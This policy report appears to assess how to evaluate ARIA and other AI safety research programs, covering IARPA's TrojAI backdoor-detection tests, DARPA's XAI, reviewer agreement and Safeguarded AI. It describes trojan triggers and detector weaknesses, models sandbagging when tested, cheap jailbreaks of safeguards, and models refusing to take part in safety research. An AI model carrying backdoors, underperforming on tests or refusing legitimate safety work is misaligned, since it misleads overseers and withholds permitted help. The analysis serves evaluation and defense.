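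The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts for Parliament and gave them a clean opinion for 2025–26, which means the accounts were sound. The audit did not assess whether the research was worth funding. A value-for-money examination by the Comptroller and Auditor General would be the strongest independent check available before DSIT's formal review. It could use ARIA's private records to examine how the agency selects and stops projects.

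In May 2026, an MP also asked how much of ARIA's money went to foreign companies and what Britain would gain (UK Parliament, 2026). The junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that more than 80 percent of the funding went to teams in the UK. ARIA's accounts support this, but the reply doesn't show where the benefits end up, because a British team could sell its invention abroad and a foreign team could build a factory in Britain. ARIA charges a small royalty when a foreign organization commercializes work it has funded, and records of those payments could eventually help an evaluator trace the benefits.

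Outsiders have limited ways to check such things because Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, though rules on access to environmental information still apply. Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025) reports that when the House of Lords discussed one of ARIA's areas of climate research in July 2025, peers heard that the agency publishes all its responses to environmental requests, along with annual reports and quarterly disclosures. Those disclosures are unusually detailed about contracts and payments. They made it possible to identify Technopolis and what ARIA paid it, but they don't include the report Technopolis wrote.

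### How independent a commissioned evaluation can be

An agency can pay for its own evaluation without controlling the result. ARPA-E paid for the National Academies' 2026 evaluation, but the Academies appointed the committee and published the findings. ARIA's 2025 project had much weaker protections against agency control, even though an outside firm was to do the interviews.

ARIA drafted the questionnaires, although it invited the contractor to suggest changes. ARIA's chief finance and operating officer led the panel that chose the winning bid. ARIA would contact the interviewees first and own any intellectual property from the work, and it could end the contract at 90 days' notice. It could also extend the contract for two years. At the same annual price, the extension would be worth about £160,000, twice the original fee. A contractor hoping for the extension would have some reason to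 avoid conclusions that embarrassed ARIA, though there is no evidence that Technopolis did so.

The interviewees had a stronger reason to be careful, because ARIA wanted every response stored on its own data platform and did not promise anonymity in its request. A team that complained about its program director would be doing so on the record, to the organization that could stop its project. If most teams praised ARIA, an evaluator could not tell how many were sincere.

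ARIA also wanted the report to be "useful for our story-telling purposes" when it described its impact to outsiders, and asked for a contractor who could create "compelling narratives". This conflicts with evaluation because a failed project may be the most informative case but the least useful for publicity. If ARIA publishes only the successful cases from a private report, readers will be unable to tell what it left out.

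The defense of this arrangement is that ARIA wanted to learn. Its staff may speak more frankly about mistakes if Parliament and the press won't read the report, and a contractor working in ARIA's office, as ARIA preferred, may understand the agency better. This is a good argument for having a private review as well as a public evaluation, but a less convincing one for ARIA keeping the funded teams' answers to itself, because the teams would probably speak more freely if ARIA couldn't see who had said what.

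The most valuable safeguard would be to give the evaluator the right to publish. ARIA could check a draft for errors and remove trade secrets within a fixed time, but could not block the report or change its conclusions. ARIA should also publish the questions, method and reporting date before the evaluation begins, so that readers would notice if it dropped an unfavorable measure.

A small outside panel, including someone skeptical of the ARPA model, could choose the evaluator and decide on any extension. DSIT could appoint the panel, though as ARIA's sponsor it has an interest in a good result. The evaluator should draw its own sample from a complete list of applicants and projects, including canceled ones, and store the answers where ARIA's staff can't link them to individual teams. ARIA could hire a different firm to write its success stories.

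None of this would require ministers to choose ARIA's research or shorten its time horizon. ARIA's third group of program directors starts in May 2027, so the agency has time to put these arrangements in place before those directors issue their first calls for proposals. It could then measure applicants before any of them received money, and follow both funded and rejected applicants from the same date.

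## What to measure in an AI safety program

An evaluator who follows ARIA's funded and rejected teams from the same date still has to decide what to record about them. AI safety research tries to prevent harm from people misusing AI systems or from the systems acting in ways their developers did not intend. Most of the measures that evaluators used for ARPA-E are poorly suited to this research.

### Why energy measures transfer badly

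Follow-on funding is some evidence of a battery company's value because customers pay for better batteries. Few customers will pay to lower a risk that falls mostly on other people, so a safety technique can be valuable without attracting any investor. Private money will go mainly to safety products that businesses want to buy, such as filters that stop users from tricking a company's chatbot. Patents are rare, since safety researchers usually publish their methods and AI companies can keep theirs secret. Papers are plentiful, but counting them favors universities, as it does in energy.

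A program may also aim to prevent something from happening. Suppose a useful program would cut the yearly chance of a serious AI accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a useless one would leave it at 2 percent. The chance of five years without an accident is 0.99^5, or 95 percent, with the useful program and 0.98^5, or 90 percent, with the useless one. An evaluator who initially thought the program was equally likely to be useful or useless would, after five years without an accident, put the chance that it was useful at only 51 percent. If there were an accident in that time, the figure would fall to about 34 percent, which is still far from proving that the program failed.

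AI systems also change much faster than energy technologies. A price target for grid batteries can stay relevant for a decade. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, invited proposals for an AI security program called TrojAI in May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By the end of the program, its staff were worried about models with tens or hundreds of billions.

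### Tests that the researchers can't see

An independent team can build test cases, keep them secret and run every research team's method on them. This produces results within months, and a research team can't score well just by describing its work persuasively. TrojAI is the best example because IARPA built the whole program around such tests.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden change that makes an AI model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, such as a phrase in a text or a patch on an image. IARPA began the TrojAI program in 2020 to detect trojans in finished models, and in 2022 extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, among developments since the program ended, so the program apparently ran for about five years.

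University and company teams developed the detectors, and staff from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and research laboratories at Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Sandia tested them. The teams submitted their software, the testers ran it on models the teams had never seen, and NIST published the scores on a leaderboard. A detector's main score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1.0.

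In the April 2024 round, on large language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. But every trigger in that test worked more than 95 percent of the time, so the leaderboard didn't show how well the detectors handled less reliable triggers. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with such triggers, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to about 0.5. This matters because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trigger that always works. But 12 models is a small sample, and detectors from an earlier round on question answering held up much better, with a median fall of less than 0.05.

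A hidden test can therefore mislead, even if nobody leaks it, when its cases are made the same way as the practice ones. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily overfit to the details of a round. In a separate experiment, testers trained simple classifiers to recognize from a model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The classifiers' best scores averaged 0.998 if the trojaned response had come immediately after the trigger during training, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. An agency could reduce this problem by having its testers hold back a whole type of attack until the final round.

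Evaluators also need to know how the same model would have scored without the program's technique. *Safetywashing* (2024) warned that many safety scores rise with models' general capabilities, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Several rising scores may also reflect a single improvement. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were and how they handled harm that depends on context. The researchers also warned that models may deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when they detect a test.

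### What TrojAI and Explainable AI left behind

The section on commercial and governmental impact in TrojAI's final report mostly describes the danger of trojans and names no agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector. Researchers around the world used the program's datasets, though IARPA had hoped for more outside involvement. Other DARPA and IARPA programs were planning to continue the work.

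The report concludes that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. It also describes today's largest models as "an unsolved security challenge" and says that defenders can't be sure they have completely removed a trojan. These conclusions can both be true because the program's objectives were set before those models existed. Its work on large language models could begin only after Meta released the LLaMA models in February 2023, three years into the program. The program manager, the testers and the funded teams helped write the report, so its admissions of failure are more convincing than its praise.

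DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program set a goal that was harder to score. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017 so that people could "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Before any team had an award, Gunning briefed bidders on the test problems, evaluation, milestones and deliverables (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Gunning's 2017 update, which has the same title, lists questions that users should be able to answer, including when a system fails and how to correct its errors.

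In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a program that separated developers from evaluators less than TrojAI did. One team drew on the psychology of explanation to help an evaluator design a testing framework, but the developers used that framework to test their own systems, measuring whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. The test problems involved identifying events in multimedia data or controlling an autonomous system in simulated missions.

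A team that tests its own explanations may choose a task where those explanations happen to help. Trust is also an ambiguous measure, since an explanation that makes people trust a faulty system would raise the score while making them less safe. An evaluator should count extra trust as a benefit only when the system is right, and count extra doubt as a benefit when it is wrong.

*DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI* quotes the agency's plan to finish with a library of software modules that the military or companies could develop further. The library is an output, and to learn whether it led to an outcome, an evaluator would have to find people who use it and a decision it changed.

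### Whether results hold on newer models

By a program's fifth year, its first experiments will concern models that few people still use. Repeating them on the most capable current models would show whether the findings apply only to older or smaller systems.

TrojAI's record suggests that this is a demanding test. One of its two main approaches, weight analysis, looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It worked much better on small models than on large, complex ones. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language until the teams substantially reworked them. The program did not cover frontier models with more than about seven billion parameters.

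A failed replication is hard to interpret if the second team had less time or computing power than the first, and a successful one can mislead if developers trained the new model on published examples of the test. To prevent this, the security company Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private. Outsiders also can't apply a method that reads a model's parameters if the developer keeps them secret. They may have to use a less capable model whose parameters are public, or let the developer decide which results anyone can check.

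A program could set aside money at the start for an outside team to repeat its main experiments every year, on models the team chooses. The evaluator would then know whether the results held up the first time and how quickly they go out of date.

### Whether anyone relies on the work

Adoption by an AI developer or a government institute is the closest equivalent to a sale. By year five, it can show that someone responsible for a real system thought a method was worth the effort of using it.

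The most convincing evidence is a dated record of a change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of how well OpenAI's model resisted biological misuse. SecureBio gained access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, with separate biological filters turned off, had rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. The practical effect was probably smaller than this sounds, because variants with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

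Adoption can be a misleading measure if the developer was about to do something similar anyway, or uses the method only in a minor product. Measuring adoption also favors cheap techniques that fit existing products over research on risks that may appear later. Even wide adoption can leave gaps. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two held, but the testers could break each of the other two for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defenses that developers already run. An evaluator could use such a list to see who has adopted a program's technique, but should give the program no credit for defenses that were common before it began.

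Evaluators can learn more from a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a safety case relies on a program's result, the evaluator can see what the result contributed. For example, a developer might argue that its model won't sabotage the company's safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage, which could support that argument. But two of Anthropic's models frequently refused to take part in safety research, so the result doesn't show that the models would be helpful.

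The person who writes a safety case usually wants to deploy the system, and may cite weak evidence. A developer could have cited a perfect TrojAI score as proof that its model contained no trojan, until the testers tried less reliable triggers. An evaluator can check how much a program's result matters to a safety case by removing it and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the citation is weak evidence that the program made a difference.

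### New researchers and failed approaches

A program can also matter by bringing people into the field. AI safety is young enough for this to be visible within five years, since someone who joins in the first year could be among its more experienced researchers by the fifth. The useful measure is how many still work on safety after the program stops paying them. An earlier count could include people who work on safety only because they are paid to, just as ARPA-E's scientists published on the topics the agency funded.

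This measure can mislead because the field is growing, so many of the same people would have joined anyway. It also depends on what counts as staying. A researcher who moves to an AI company may work on safety, on making its models more capable, or on both.

Rejected applicants are a good comparison group for a program's fellows. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 researchers with mentors in each cohort. About 600 applicants reached the third stage for its empirical research streams in summer 2026. If 60 percent of fellows and 40 percent of narrowly rejected applicants were still in the field three years later, an evaluator would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A single cohort might be enough, although the fellows may have been more committed from the start.

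Showing that an approach does not work is one of the few results a program can complete within five years. TrojAI's finding that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large models could save another funder from paying to rediscover it. But failures are easy to produce, and a poor attempt can discredit a good idea. The evaluator should check that the team made a serious attempt, found out why it failed and published enough detail for others to repeat it. A method that fails on today's models may also work on later ones.

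A negative result is worth more if informed people had expected a positive one. Before an experiment begins, the program could ask ten outside researchers to predict the result. They would learn little from a failure that nine of them had predicted, but if they were evenly split, a failure would settle their disagreement. The evaluator could then ask whether any of them changed their plans.

### How far to trust expert judgment

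Someone still has to judge whether a result matters, and evaluators usually ask a panel of experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far such experts agree. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

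Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers from a different discussion. The preferences matched 53 percent of the time before discussion and 49 percent afterward, both close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion seemed to improve agreement only where a researcher reported strong confidence. Agreement in those cases rose from 59 to 68 percent, but they made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, so the increase could be due to chance. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

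To see what this means for a review panel, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives p = 0.87. A majority of three reviewers is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 95 percent. The same calculation for the other levels of agreement gives:

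| Agreement between two reviewers | One reviewer right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (all pairs, before discussion) | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 77% (also at least two points apart) | 87% | 95% | 98% |

Three reviewers are enough to choose between two proposals when one is clearly better. Across all pairs of proposals, however, even five reviewers would choose the worse one more than a quarter of the time, and a panel would need more than 40 members to be right 95 percent of the time. An evaluator can therefore trust a panel to separate very good work from very bad work, but not to rank a program's middling projects.

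Even these figures are too optimistic if reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the whole field shares a false belief that leads every reviewer to pick the worse proposal in a fifth of pairs. Two reviewers could still agree 77 percent of the time, but a panel of three would be right only about 74 percent of the time. No panel, however large, could be right more than 80 percent of the time. All ten researchers came from MATS or from Constellation, a research center, so they may well share some assumptions. Shared mistakes matter especially for an ARPA-style agency, which exists partly to fund ideas that most experts wrongly dismiss.

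Some disagreement is easy to reduce. In the recorded discussions, 37 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing, didn't know of earlier work, or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer the question. Letting applicants reply to reviewers, as ARPA-E does, could help with these. Another 44 percent came from different views of what would work or what mattered. By year five, experiments may have settled some disagreements about what would work, so a panel may judge finished research more reliably than proposals, though *TASTE* did not test this.

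AI models can't yet replace such a panel. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs. In 95 percent of trials, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same setup, it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, and this is the kind of comparison a program manager makes between applications to one program.

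The comparison with humans was not quite fair, because the researchers could discuss their answers and the models could not. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Newer models are not always better at this task. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both came out after Fable 5 and do very well on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank models reliably.

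In the same exchange, one of the *TASTE* researchers said that research judgment is easier to test when experiments have measurable results. Before relying on a model, an evaluator could check how well it predicts such results, and leave people to judge whether the results matter for safety.

### The UK's research-council evaluation

The UK is also evaluating AI research in a more conventional way. In a contract notice, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2025) announced a five-year study of its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's AI investments between 2013 and 2029. The council (EPSRC) is a public funder of academic research. Frontier Economics, the only bidder, won the contract for £499,060, more than six times what ARIA paid Technopolis.

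UKRI divided the study into three phases. Starting in 2024/25, the consultants were to carry out a full impact evaluation of investments made from 2013 to 2024. In 2026 they were to assess the health of the UK's AI "ecosystem". A final evaluation, due to be published in 2029/30, will combine the two and add the investments made from 2024 to 2029.

This schedule has advantages over ARIA's private survey because UKRI fixed the dates in advance and planned to publish the final evaluation, and because the oldest grants were already about eleven years old when the study began. But the final evaluation will cover investments ranging from less than a year old to 16 years old, so the consultants will need to compare grants at the same age.

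The 2026 assessment will be harder to use as evidence about EPSRC because the health of British AI also depends on private investment, immigration and discoveries made abroad. The sector could thrive even if the grants achieved little. UKRI does not mention safety in its description of the study, and a country can gain AI companies, papers and skilled researchers while its AI systems become more dangerous. An evaluator of a safety program could keep UKRI's fixed dates and public final report but would need to replace the ecosystem assessment with repeated hidden tests on the newest models.

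## Safeguarded AI as a worked example

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program would be hard to evaluate in this way, because ARIA cancelled one of the program's three parts and redirected another less than two years into the research. It is also a useful example, because ARIA has published its original plan, revised plan and reasons for the change.

### The original design

David Dalrymple, the program director, wrote the program's founding document, or thesis, which ARIA released in February 2024. The agency backed the program with £59 million over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Research began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027.

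Developers usually check an AI model's safety by sampling its behavior. They ask it a finite list of questions or have skilled people try to provoke harmful responses, and release the model if they find little harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that such tests can reveal a problem but give little confidence that none remains. He wanted a quantitative guarantee, a proof that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit under every condition in a defined set.

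*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper Dalrymple wrote with colleagues, describes three components that such a guarantee needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right

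For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model would cover demand, generators, lines and weather. One specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A powerful AI could search for the proof, and a much simpler program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" because it would keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

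Testing alone could hardly establish a limit that low, because a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without harm to be 95 percent confident of it (0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05). But a proof applies only to the world the model describes. If the model omits the possibility that one storm brings down two lines at once, the grid can fail even though the proof is correct.

The program had three technical areas, and Dalrymple intended each to disprove an objection.

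| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (at first "scaffolding") | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Experts who are not mathematicians model their own systems |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI can't compete on cost | In simulation, a controller with proven safety limits outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organization runs such a system in production |

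For tooling, ARIA funded 22 theory projects to produce a single shared definition of the modeling language. It planned to give one British nonprofit £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for the machine-learning work. For applications, nine teams began preparatory work in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA wanted the program to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

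### The theory of change, step by step

Dalrymple's thesis includes what he called an "aspirational" theory of change. The steps below follow it, with a suggested test for each.

1. Researchers build a language and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. This step would gain support if engineers at a grid operator used the tools to write a model that correctly predicted events withheld from them. It would lose support if only specialists could use the tools, or if real events kept falling outside the model's stated limits.
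2. AI systems use the tools to build models, find proofs and train controllers that meet the specifications. The evidence in favor would be a certified controller that beats the best uncertified one in both normal operation and rare emergencies. If proofs succeed only for controllers too cautious to be useful, the step has failed.
3. An organization relies on a certified system in its daily work. An evaluator should check whether it still does so a year after ARIA's money ends.
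4. Experts and governments come to see the approach as practical. In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple estimated that people then expected it to need 30 years of research and to deliver 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. After a successful program, they would expect 13 years and 6 percent. Annual surveys could measure this, and would count against the program if opinions changed just as much among people who had never heard of its work.
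5. AI developers and governments agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. Dalrymple argued that this would become a rational choice if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value. Binding commitments would support this step. Widespread open release of equally powerful AI without safeguards would count strongly against it.
6. The safeguarded systems protect humanity from dangerous AI. Nobody could observe this within five years.

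The fourth step leaves little room for error, because the hoped-for estimates of 13 years and 6 percent only just pass the thresholds of 15 years and 5 percent. The chain is also long. If, for illustration, each of the first five steps had a 50 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all five would succeed about 3 percent of the time. However, Dalrymple thought that a successful demonstration in any one of the three technical areas would make the program worthwhile, even if the full chain did not succeed.

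### What ARIA changed

Longterm Wiki (2026), an online database, lists these changes under November 2025: a wider tooling area, a new focus on cybersecurity, and the cancellation of second phases for machine learning (£18 million) and applications (£8.4 million). ARIA's pages confirm the changes and the £18 million figure, but they give no amount for the second phase of applications and show that the two cancellations came at different times.

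In November 2025, ARIA published an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, about ending the selection of a machine-learning team. He said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would "come online soon by default". ARIA would instead extend the tooling work beyond controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically proven security, to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

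After the machine-learning change, ARIA let the existing applications teams finish but dropped the planned second phase on physical systems in favor of cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent. It also said that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that dangerous AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. In the notice on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dates the machine-learning change to "late last year", so it must have written the notice in 2026, and Longterm Wiki had recorded the cancellation by 22 March.

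The program's ultimate aim then also changed. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tooling and said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would instead try to make society more resilient. In its November announcement, ARIA had said that its conviction in the program's vision was unchanged. Six months later, it had largely given up on the fifth step of the original theory of change, which was the program's route to reducing the risk from the most powerful AI.

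Ammann's replacement theory of change has three routes to impact. Funded teams produce verified systems that people use, outsiders build on the free toolkit after 2027, and working examples persuade engineers and policymakers that verified guarantees are possible. An evaluator can test the first route while the program is still running, but the other two will mostly take longer.

### Active management or a failed plan

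ARIA's account of the cancellation closely matches the ARPA model. Its stated policy, in its 2024–25 annual report, is to put more into its most promising areas and leave the others. Dalrymple had warned in his thesis that the structure of the machine-learning work might change. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed. ARIA therefore stopped before committing the £18 million.

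A skeptic could interpret the same events as a failure to find anyone suitable. In its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for a British nonprofit with world-class cybersecurity, an unusually strong board and at least £3.6 million in commitments from other funders. Dalrymple had wondered in his thesis whether Britain could attract strong enough candidates. If none applied, ARIA would have selected nobody regardless of how fast AI was improving, and that progress would have been a convenient explanation.

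ARIA also had warning of this progress. Its June 2025 call required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and forecast how general AI progress would affect the results. About three months later, close to the 1 October deadline, ARIA decided that the same progress had removed much of the award's value. By Dalrymple's own account, the trend had built up over four or five models, so ARIA may have had enough evidence to cancel before it asked teams to write proposals of up to 50 pages.

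These records would help an evaluator decide between the two readings:

| Evidence | Active management | Failed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of candidates | ARIA had at least one team it would otherwise have funded | No team met the requirements |
| Forecasts written before the decision | ARIA had named a level of AI progress that would make the award unnecessary | ARIA gave this reason only afterward |
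| Options considered | ARIA compared several uses for the £18 million, including other programs | ARIA assumed the money would stay in this program |
| Treatment of tooling | ARIA asked whether AI progress would make this work unnecessary too | ARIA applied the argument only to machine learning |
| AI abilities by the end of 2027 | Public models can do most of what the award would have paid for | Important abilities are still missing |

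Judging by the public evidence, the cancellation itself looks like active management. ARIA acted quickly, explained its decision and avoided a large expense. Later advances in AI have also supported Dalrymple's forecast about finding proofs. But as with ARPA-E's Ceres project, good management can follow a poor choice, so an evaluator should judge the original plan, the decision to stop and the replacement separately.

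The replacement is the hardest of the three to justify on the available evidence. If AI will soon learn to write proofs without ARIA's help, it may also soon learn to build the tools for managing them. The turn to cybersecurity also matches the background of Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive after Gur. She had run HACMS, the DARPA program that ARIA cites as proof that verified software can withstand expert attackers. Her expertise may have improved the decision, but an evaluator should ask whether anyone argued for a different field.

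### Results by December 2026

The program has mostly produced outputs so far. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The theory teams were due to hand over their shared language definition in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still described it as an intended output, though ARIA may not have updated the text. At least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, but projects also close when they finish on schedule, so this number doesn't show whether ARIA ended any early.

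The cybersecurity work is better designed for evaluation. In its May 2026 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA offered £20 million for teams that use AI to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its security. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and proving, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check exactly what they proved.

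This design still has weaknesses as a measure of progress. The targets change every cycle with ARIA's approval, so a rising success rate could mean the targets have become easier. A week is also a short time to attack a complex system, although the red team can watch the work throughout. Ammann acknowledged in a letter to potential applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the more basic limit that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions.

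By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. In its call, ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, plus the red team. Eight teams at £2.5 million each would use the entire £20 million, so ARIA has presumably made smaller awards or found more money. It is still accepting applications. If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, their first cycle ended in late October. ARIA has not yet reported any red-team results on its program pages.

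### A field that advances without the program

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, used to be extremely slow. ARIA's call cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. That baseline was changing quickly while ARIA revised its plan, and an evaluator who still used seL4 for comparison would credit ARIA with an enormous improvement for almost any success.

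Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then Anthropic's new coding agent, could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to guide it. A 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites found that off-the-shelf models could produce verified code from a specification in 82 percent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 percent in another. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

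The most relevant advance came on 22 October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

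This result supports ARIA's decision to cancel the machine-learning award. A team that started in January 2026 would have been working for less than ten months when Anthropic and Theorem announced the result. But the team was also meant to model physical systems and train controllers that AI could verify. Proving that a library won't crash doesn't show that public AI can do either of these, so the result confirms only part of Dalrymple's forecast.

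It also makes the cybersecurity work harder to justify. ARIA's own standard is that a program's goal should be unlikely to be achieved without ARIA, and one AI company and its partner have now verified far more pieces of software than ARIA's eight teams are likely to attempt. To add something, ARIA's teams need to prove properties that matter more or get verified software into use where companies would not. For example, ARIA's call suggests building a verified version of SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. An SSH server could be proven never to crash and still let in the wrong person. Proving that it admits only authorized users would be a larger achievement, provided nobody else was about to do it.

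There is no public evidence that Safeguarded AI contributed to the Anthropic and Theorem project. Anthropic names Theorem as its partner, and ARIA does not claim any part in the work on its program page. The program may have contributed indirectly, since ARIA publishes its tooling research openly. An evaluator could check whether the project team used any of that research, hired people ARIA had trained, or chose its goal because of ARIA's argument. Anthropic's influence on ARIA is easier to document, because ARIA cites Claude's discovery of software flaws in its call as a reason for the whole effort.

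Fast progress also reduces the value of a given improvement. Suppose that public AI tools double the size of the software they can verify every d months, and that ARIA's toolkit multiplies that size by m. The toolkit then puts its users ahead of everyone else by:

d × log₂(m) months

If the toolkit multiplies the size by four and the field doubles it every 12 months, the lead is 24 months. If the field doubles it every four months, the lead is only eight months. These numbers are illustrative, but the lead depends on how fast the field improves, so an evaluator should measure ARIA's contribution against the newest public tools every year, rather than against what was possible in 2024. A short lead may still be valuable if attackers are improving just as fast.

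### A five-year evaluation plan

The following plan would suit a program with Safeguarded AI's budget and its current focus on secure software. All its numbers are illustrative.

Each year, independent specialists would choose 100 pieces of real software and write a security property to prove for each. They would keep these tasks secret from the funded teams and from AI developers. A separate team would attempt each task twice, once with the program's toolkit and once with the best tools from elsewhere, using the best public AI model and the same computing budget and time limit both times. A task would count as solved only if an automatic checker accepted the proof and a red team then failed to make the software violate the property.

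The program's "lead" is the share of tasks solved with its toolkit minus the share solved with the other tools. Because both attempts use the newest model, general AI progress raises both shares and can't by itself create a lead. The lead will understate the program's value if the other tools' developers have borrowed from its published work, so the evaluator should also record any borrowing.

Before the first award, the program director and ten outside experts would each predict what share of tasks public tools would solve in each later year. If public tools beat the median prediction by 20 percentage points, the director would have to justify again every award meant to produce the same ability. ARIA could have applied such a rule in 2025. A public forecast from 2024 would have let outsiders check whether AI had progressed past the point at which the machine-learning award lost its value.

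| Year | Evaluator's work | Continue if | Change if | Stop if | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record all applicants and forecasts; test public tools alone | Public tools solve under 50% of tasks | They solve 50–80%, so the program needs harder targets | They solve over 80% and no harder target seems worthwhile | £0.5m |
| 2 | First comparison using the toolkit | Lead is at least 10 points | Lead is smaller | Too early to stop | £0.6m |
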